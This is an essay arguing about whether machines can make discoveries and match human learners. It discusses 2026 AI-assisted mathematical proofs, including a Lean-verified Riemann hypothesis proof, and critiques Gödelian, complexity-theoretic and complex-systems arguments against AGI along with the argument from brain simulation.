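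In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. One mathematician called some of the texts AI rubbish, while another found that the ones he read cited earlier work better than before.

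It is also unclear who chose the problems. Some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had thought of them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of the work that people usually credit to a scientist's imagination, rather than only answering questions that people had asked.

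Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement is the problem everyone cares about. In September OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code probably did solve the problem, but by a different route from the paper's.

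### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is one half, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their subject.

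The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

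Claude worked with Alpöge, who started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a comparable result in an easier setting. Stepanov's method used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many of them the proof needed. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". This is his own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude, but it is hard to see why a mathematician would give away credit he had earned for such a result.

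An OpenAI model also built on human work when it solved part of another famous problem, about whether the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics is mathematically sound. It used methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

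Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it depends on structures that people created. A sceptic may conclude that the originality in both cases was human, but anyone who denies Claude all credit because its methods came from others must also deny it to most mathematicians. Newton depended on Kepler, and Alpöge depended on Stepanov. Turing's question about the seed planted by teaching applies to them as well as to Claude.

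### Proofs that nobody understands

Defenders of the argument from science have a stronger reply, that these systems have produced results without explanations. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the Riemann proof was very likely correct but no human understood it yet. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He had a machine-written prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. The five physicists who checked the 1,147-page proof of the Yang–Mills result wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" it.

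Caraiani thinks mathematicians need to know both that something is true and why. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, gives her view and a similar one from the number theorist Dongryul Kim. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. The proof had simplified Kim's own work, but he did not know whether anybody understood it.

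How much this helps the argument depends on what counts as an explanation. Chomsky and his co-authors asked for the ability to say what could and could not be the case. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets that standard, since it shows that the function could not be zero anywhere else, so by that standard an AI system has contributed to an explanation. If an explanation must also give people insight, the system has not yet contributed to one, or at least nobody has found the insight in those 17 million lines.

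But whether people can follow a proof depends partly on the people. The proof that classifies all finite simple groups, a kind of algebraic structure, took about a hundred mathematicians and more than 10,000 pages, and very few people have understood all of it. Nobody concludes that the mathematicians who wrote it could not explain things. We would learn more by asking whether an AI system can produce a short proof that mathematicians find illuminating, or a new concept that they go on to use.

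### Research outside mathematics

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to machines, because a computer can check each attempt at a proof during training. A biologist may need months in the laboratory to find out whether an idea is right, and even a correct idea may not be worth having.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research with no such automatic check. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. The agents did all of the engineering, such as writing the code and running the experiments, without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions.

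The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the answers, and the graders knew the questions better than anyone. But there were only two papers, and authors may prefer their own approach. The result is good evidence of a weakness in the agents of mid-2026, but it isn't evidence about machines in general.

Credit for a discovery can also be hard to assign. Suppose a company announced that its model had helped discover a new enzyme, and a laboratory replied that it had been studying the enzyme for years and had given the model its unpublished findings. If the laboratory was right, the announcement would be weak evidence that AI can make a biological discovery by itself. To settle such cases, we would need a full record of what people told the model and when.

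### What a discovery would refute

One clear case is enough to refute the claim that no machine can do something. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the mathematical results of the first half of 2026 as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Astra's solutions to the two problems it solved within Epoch AI's budget also show this, under controlled conditions. Lovelace's remark about anticipating mathematical truths was reasonable when she wrote it, but it is not true of machines in general.

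Sceptics may still be right that these systems only recombine what they learned. But unless they say in advance what result would count as more than recombination, no discovery by a machine could count against their claim. They should also check that human discoveries meet the same standard.

These results do not show that people are machines either, since a person and a machine may prove the same theorem in different ways. But the sceptic can no longer use mathematical discovery as evidence for an immaterial mind.

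AI's failures so far don't show that no machine could do science, either. At the end of October, 51 of Bloom's 68 problems remained unsolved, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had made no substantial progress on either of their questions. Before August 2026, human mathematicians had also failed to solve any of the 68, some of them over several decades, and nobody concluded that no human ever could. Empirical science may be much harder for AI than mathematics has been. If no machine makes a major discovery in biology for another twenty years, that will be some evidence of an obstacle, but not of one that every possible machine would face.

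The first line of the argument is also too narrow, because it is only about scientists. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018, a little over one for every thousand people, and many of them will never discover anything important. If making discoveries were what separated people from machines, most people would count as machines.

Defenders can answer that everyone explains things. A child may work out that a torch has gone dark because its battery is flat, and test the idea by putting in a new one. Chomsky and Deutsch both think that all people have this ability, not just scientists. This is a much better account of what people have in common, but it also lowers the standard for machines, which would need only to find the fault in a torch rather than prove the Riemann hypothesis.

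## Can it be proved that a machine could, or could not, match a human learner?

A claim about every possible machine needs an argument from general principles, because no survey can include machines that nobody has built. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts such arguments about language models into five types, by the kind of limit involved. Human-level language may be impossible to compute, take absurdly long to compute, or be impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data. A particular design may be too simple, as the single-layer perceptron was for exclusive-or, or producing language may not be computation at all. Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, finds that many sceptical arguments are about learning from data, and that even the ones he can state precisely are far from a proof.

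We need to ask which machines each argument covers, whether its assumptions are true, and whether it would also rule out human learners. People do learn, so an argument that implies they can't must contain a mistake.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the modern form of a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931, every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has at least one statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

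Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be about proofs. He then constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "This system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. So if the system is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded that mechanism is false. A computer that prints mathematical truths by following a fixed program corresponds to a formal system, so there is a G it will never print. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this G is true. Lucas argued that the person therefore can't be that machine, whichever machine it is. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed more elaborate versions of the argument in two books.

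Turing had already answered an objection of this kind in 1950. He accepted that every particular machine has limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect has none. He added that a person who catches a machine in an error has beaten only that machine. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, and other machines cleverer still, and so on.

Turing's second reply depends on the order of the quantifiers, the words "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). Let F(M, q) mean that machine M fails to answer question q. Compare:

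- ∀M ∃q F(M, q): for every machine, there is a question that it fails to answer.
- ∃q ∀M F(M, q): there is a question that every machine fails to answer.

Gödel's theorem supports the claim that every consistent machine has a statement G that it can't prove. It doesn't follow that there is one statement that no machine can prove, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. For any G, an engineer can build a new machine that proves G in one step because G is one of its axioms. The new machine then has an unprovable statement of its own, which a third machine can prove.

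Lucas answered that he did not need to beat all machines at once. Let A(h, q) mean that person h can answer q. He needed only this:

- ∃h ∀M ∃q [A(h, q) ∧ F(M, q)]: there is a person who, for every machine, can answer some question that the machine can't.

If that were true, the person would differ from every machine, even if some machine did better at everything else. This is a fair reply to Turing's second point, but to answer the first, Lucas still has to show that the person can answer the question for every machine, including the one that a mechanist would say the person *is*.

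To know that a machine's G is true, you have to know that the machine is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the machine is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that conditional too. If the machine is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. For a machine as complicated as a human brain, there is no reason to think that a person could prove it either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's article appeared.

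People also misjudge consistency in much simpler cases. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic that he believed to be sound, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in it. According to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), both Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman worried that arguments of this kind assume that people are infallible. The paper proposes a different theorem, about agents that can be wrong.

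Turing said in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem limits systems that never prove anything false, but a pupil learns partly by giving wrong answers, and a machine could do the same.

The argument also seems to apply to people. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can assert without contradiction. If a limit of this sort showed that something lacks a mind, it would show that Lucas lacks one too.

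Penrose proposes that the brain relies on some physical process that no ordinary computer can reproduce, so he would not conclude that people are outside physics. Guerzhoy notes that, on this view, thinking may still be computation in some sense, but not the kind a Turing machine (Turing's mathematical model of a computer) can carry out. A brain that worked this way would still be a machine in the broad sense. If Penrose is right, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same process.

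### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation. If so, some program would behave as people do, namely the one people are already running. But they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

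They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample examples of what people do in different situations, without errors or gaps in the data. Any method of machine learning is available at no cost, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues call Ingenia's task *AI-by-Learning*:

- **Given:** a size limit *K* and a way of sampling pairs (*s*, *b*) from a distribution *D*, where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person might do in it.
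- **Task:** find a program *A*, with a description no longer than *K*, that picks a humanly possible behaviour noticeably more often than chance.

In symbols, the program must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *B* is the set of all behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* measures how long a description the situation needs. The fraction is the score of a program that picks at random. The extra amount, ε(*n*), can be small, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. The method doesn't have to succeed every time either, as long as its chance of success meets a similar condition.

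This sets a very low standard. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours, of which 5 are human in any given situation. A program that picks at random scores 5%. If *n* is 100 and ε(*n*) is 1/*n*, Ingenia's program needs to score only 6%.

Under the "Ingenia theorem", even this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. For example, if a method takes 2ⁿ steps and *n* is 100, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second needs about 40,000 years. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on an assumption that nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The best-known version of this assumption is P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check.

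The proof is a *reduction*. It shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which earlier work had shown to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, you can sample strings of *n* bits, each labeled 0 or 1. You know that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does more than slightly better than guessing, and you have to find out which is true.

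The reduction works like this:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Treat each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour", and run the method.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. With 40,000 of them, the standard error is a quarter of a percentage point, so a program that is right 51% of the time stands out from one that guesses.
4. If the program beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, even after several runs, there almost certainly isn't one.

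So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. If the second can't exist, neither can the first.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that existing systems are at best "decoys". But they also say that replicating human thought by computation is possible in principle, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. So even if the theorem is right, it doesn't show that people are not machines or that no possible machine could match them.

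### Does the proof concern human behaviour?

The weak step is the second, which treats arbitrary labelled strings as if they were human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* has two meanings in the argument. It is informally described as the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution that an efficient process can sample from. Ingenia's method has to work only on the distribution of human behaviour, but the reduction applies it to distributions that may be unrelated to human behaviour.

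If *D* can be any such distribution, the theorem is about learning anything at all from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method can do that efficiently, given standard assumptions. For example, a cryptographic hash function is easy to compute, but it scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the output from examples. Human behaviour has far more structure than that output. People playing chess nearly always make legal moves, and people writing English rarely produce random letters.

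Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. He adds a simpler case, telling dark images from light ones by their average brightness, which is certainly tractable.

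A problem that is hard in general can be easy in the cases that matter. In the satisfiability problem, you have to set each of many variables to true or false so that a list of conditions is met. If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every case, but fast methods do solve all the cases in which each condition involves only two variables. To prove their claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and nobody has the mathematical description of it that they would need.

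They can reply that they allowed only distributions that an efficient process could generate. Human behaviour presumably comes from such a process, and Guerzhoy says they treat this restriction as significant. He answers that it is much too weak, because an efficient process can also generate endless gibberish that no person would write.

Another possible defence is that people can carry out almost any procedure, including procedures that nobody can learn from examples. Someone could encrypt messages by hand with a secret random key, and no machine could learn to predict the results. But no other person could either, so the example hardly shows that machines can't learn as humans do. Guerzhoy also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads, since they have little working memory. If they use pen and paper, the written steps may make the procedure easier to learn.

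The choice of learning method matters too. Every method favours some patterns over others, a preference researchers call its *inductive bias*. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were biased towards patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. Perhaps nobody will ever find the right bias for learning human behaviour, but no one has proved that.

Guerzhoy claims only that the proof fails to rule out machines that learn to behave like people, not that he has shown such machines are possible. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, has since accepted his critique for publication.

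Children also pose a problem for the theorem, because they learn to behave like the people around them from far less data than Ingenia could collect. A defender of the theorem can attribute this to the brain children inherit, but then evolution must have produced that brain. Guerzhoy argues that if producing creatures with human language is intractable, and evolution is a physical process, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

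An easier response is to deny that this particular problem is intractable. That is compatible with P ≠ NP, and it is what we would expect from Guerzhoy's earlier paper. However, the example of evolution doesn't show that engineers will succeed soon, since evolution took billions of years and occurred across a whole planet.

Fodor's own argument against computational theories of the mind has a similar difficulty. A thinking creature has to work out which of its many beliefs to change when something happens, and in general this *frame problem* is intractable. But people don't solve it perfectly either. For example, they forget that the clocks have changed and arrive an hour late. To match a human, a machine would only have to handle the problem as well as people do.

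### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a broader claim. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They say that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person, and that this holds for any AI software that anyone might invent. In outline, they argue:

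1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

They define a *complex system* as one that has interacting parts, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and keeps developing new kinds of behaviour. They count all organisms as complex systems, along with much else in nature, such as turbulent water.

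The mathematical core of the argument, which they restated in October 2026, concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in a single case equals the average over all cases:

lim (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*] as *T* → ∞

Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who each roll once.

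Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of the opposite from the physicist Ole Peters. You bet all your money on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies it by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the bet seems to earn 5% a round. But one head and one tail, in either order, turn $100 into $90. Over many rounds, heads and tails come up about equally often, so your money changes by a factor of about √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%.

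Both figures are correct. If a huge number of people started with $100 and played 100 rounds, they would have about $13,150 each on average. A player with exactly 50 heads would have about 52 cents. Only about 14% of players would end with more than they started with, and a tiny number of lucky ones would hold most of the money. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what was likely to happen to any one player.

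Landgrebe and Smith then apply the idea to machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on *n* examples,

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer to example *i*, *y*ᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures the difference. This tells developers how the model will do in use only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the new cases will always come from a different distribution. They conclude that nobody can ever collect adequate examples of human intelligence.

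This argument has gaps. A process can be non-ergodic even if its distribution never changes. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. You draw one at random and toss it forever. The average over all such experiments is 50% heads, but your own average will be 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet nothing about it changes with time, and ten tosses are usually enough to tell which coin you have.

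Peters's gamble is also easy to model, as the last few paragraphs show. Landgrebe and Smith accept this and reply that real complex systems lack such regular patterns. But their argument then depends on how irregular human life is, which can't be inferred from non-ergodicity. People's lives contain many regularities, such as grammar, gravity and school timetables.

A model trained on past data is not guaranteed to do well on new cases, but that does not mean it will fail. It may have learned something that still holds. Physics students, for example, learn from old examples and can then work out the orbit of a satellite that nobody has launched.

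### Why people can cope

Humans also learn from a finite past and have to act in the same changing world. If that made general intelligence impossible, humans would not have it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. They add that much of intelligence is practical and operates below consciousness, and that nobody could ever supply training data for this practical part. In their book, they attribute success in conversation to the knowledge and abilities that speakers share and to each speaker's own intentions.

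But this answer mostly restates the fact that people cope. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who say that complex systems obey the laws of physics, so they can't credit this ability to an immaterial soul. On their own account, a physical system copes with the unpredictable world without anyone having given it a mathematical model of that world. They deny that the brain is a machine of any kind, but it is one in the broad sense of the word. Their argument therefore doesn't support reading (c), that humans are not machines of any kind. It could support reading (d), that humans can do things no machine could do, but only if "machine" means one that people build from mathematical models.

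Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist who taught at the same university as Smith, reviewed the book in detail in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He says that "cannot" may mean either that we know of no way to model complex systems or that no way is possible. He says that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first. They often write that no *known* or *existing* kind of mathematics will do.

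Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that modelling the mind would take a mathematical discovery greater than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as good as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that prehistoric hunters couldn't have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith don't offer a proof like the one for the halting problem, which assumes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction.

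Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But a perpetual motion machine would violate a well-tested law of physics, and they don't name any law that AGI would violate. Nature also contains billions of human brains but no perpetual motion machines.

Rapaport also thinks they set the standard too high. They say that self-driving cars, for example, need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. He replies that the cars need only have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. People act on incomplete knowledge all the time, miss puns, and sometimes fail to respond properly in an emergency. He suggests that incomplete models may even be necessary, because a creature that tried to take everything into account would never act.

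Landgrebe and Smith can fairly respond that an incomplete model works only until something happens that it doesn't cover. This is a danger with current AI, and it may be a good reason not to let a system work unsupervised. But experiments are needed to find out how often this happens, and whether it happens to machines more than to people.

Rapaport finds one passage that comes closer to a real impossibility argument, the claim that any approximation of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. Weather forecasts have this problem, because a small error today grows until the forecast for a particular day next month is worthless. But the simulated weather still looks like weather, with plausible storms and dry spells. Similarly, a machine might be unable to predict what your sister will say next Tuesday and still hold a sensible conversation with her. To match human learners,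 it has to fall within the range of human abilities, but it doesn't have to copy any one person.

The second line of the argument, that the only way to AGI is to emulate the brain, is the most doubtful. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system works in detail, from simulation, which may produce the same results in another way. Most AI researchers want the results rather than a copy of the brain. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

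Their third argument is also questionable. Rapaport notes that they count steam engines and computers as complex systems, yet engineers build both. People can make things they can't fully model. For example, people bred dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

### The argument from simulation

The opposite argument starts from the fact that the brain is a physical object of limited size. If a computer can simulate every such object, it can simulate a brain, and the simulation should respond as the brain would. So some machine could match a human learner.

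The second step needs a principle about physics. The Church–Turing thesis is not enough, because it is only the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could compute by following a fixed procedure with pencil and paper, such as long division. It leaves open whether a machine can simulate a thunderstorm or a brain.

In 1985 Deutsch proposed a stronger claim, now known as the *Church–Turing–Deutsch principle*. It says that a universal computer, using finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch showed that ordinary computers don't meet this condition for quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that would. According to quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over time *t* in line with the operator

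*U*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/ħ)

where *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the energy of the system and ħ is a constant of nature. Given *H* and the system's starting state, a quantum computer can calculate how the system will develop as accurately as you like. This is the principle behind Deutsch's confidence that somebody could program a computer to create explanations.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a version that needs less physics in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued:

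1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they do, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

He used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Among other things, a disaster or a decision not to build AI might prevent it. The emulation would have to copy the brain's internal processes only closely enough to reproduce roughly the same patterns of behaviour, so it might work at the level of nerve cells without tracking every particle.

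Chalmers added an argument from evolution that doesn't depend on copying a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without planning ahead, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too.

Landgrebe and Smith make three replies to the argument based on Deutsch's principle. The first is that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and that existing physics describes only idealised situations well. They are right that nobody has proved the principle, so the argument from simulation is conditional on it. If Penrose is correct about the brain, the principle may even be false for both ordinary and quantum computers. But that would count only against computers, not against every artificial system.

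Their second reply is that the argument assumes we already have the Hamiltonian and the starting state. For a brain, that would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. No one has such a description or any way to make the measurements it would require. This is a strong objection to the idea that engineers could soon copy a person atom by atom.

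It is much less effective against Chalmers. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, which is more than a thousand trillion times smaller than 10²⁶. In 2024 researchers published a map of all the roughly 140,000 nerve cells in a fruit fly's brain, and a simple simulation based on it correctly predicted which cells take part in some feeding behaviour. But a map alone may not be enough. Biologists have had a map of a roundworm's 302 nerve cells since 1986, and for decades they could not reproduce the worm's behaviour from it, partly because it doesn't show how strongly each cell affects the others. Nobody knows how much detail a working emulation of a human brain would need.

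It is also possible to produce a brain without measuring one. A fertilised egg, with its fairly small genome, grows into a child who can learn. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the genome works only inside a living cell and a womb, which add their own complexity to the process. That is true, and it may make the process very hard to imitate, but the process still works without a mathematical model.

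In the second reply, Landgrebe and Smith also write that they do not claim that a complex system is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. They concede that such a system could be simulated in principle even if nobody can obtain the model in practice. So their claim that AGI is mathematically impossible is a claim about what people can find out. If a suitable program exists but nobody can ever find it, AGI will never arrive, but a possible machine could still match a human learner.

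Their third reply is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would follow only one of the many courses that events might take. But people cannot predict all of their surroundings either, and everyone lives only one life, so this reply sets a higher standard for the machine than for the human. If the simulated brain received the same signals as the original and responded in the same way, it would cope as well as the original does.

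### Possible in principle and achievable in practice

The argument from simulation shows, at most, that a suitable machine is possible in principle. It doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine, that it would run at a useful speed, or that today's methods lead towards it. An ordinary computer may need 2³⁰⁰ numbers to describe the quantum state of 300 particles with two possible states each, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

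The difficulty of the task today is also not enough to prove that it is impossible in practice. A working machine would settle the question faster than a proof. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone proves it is possible.

Someone who accepts mechanism already believes that people are machines that learn as humans do, so the only remaining question is whether anyone could *make* such a machine. If brains work entirely by physical law, an artificial copy with the same materials in the same arrangement would work the same way, and no known law forbids making one. Someone who rejects mechanism will not accept this argument, because it assumes that the copy would have everything a person has.

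A simulation could behave as if it had a mind without having one. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and Searle held that a simulated brain wouldn't understand anything either. Rapaport replies that simulating some things amounts to doing them. A computer that writes music in the style of Bach really does write music. The same seems partly true of learning. If a simulated pupil started with no French and could hold a conversation in French after two years of lessons, it would have gained an ability. Whether it felt anything during the lessons would still be an open question.
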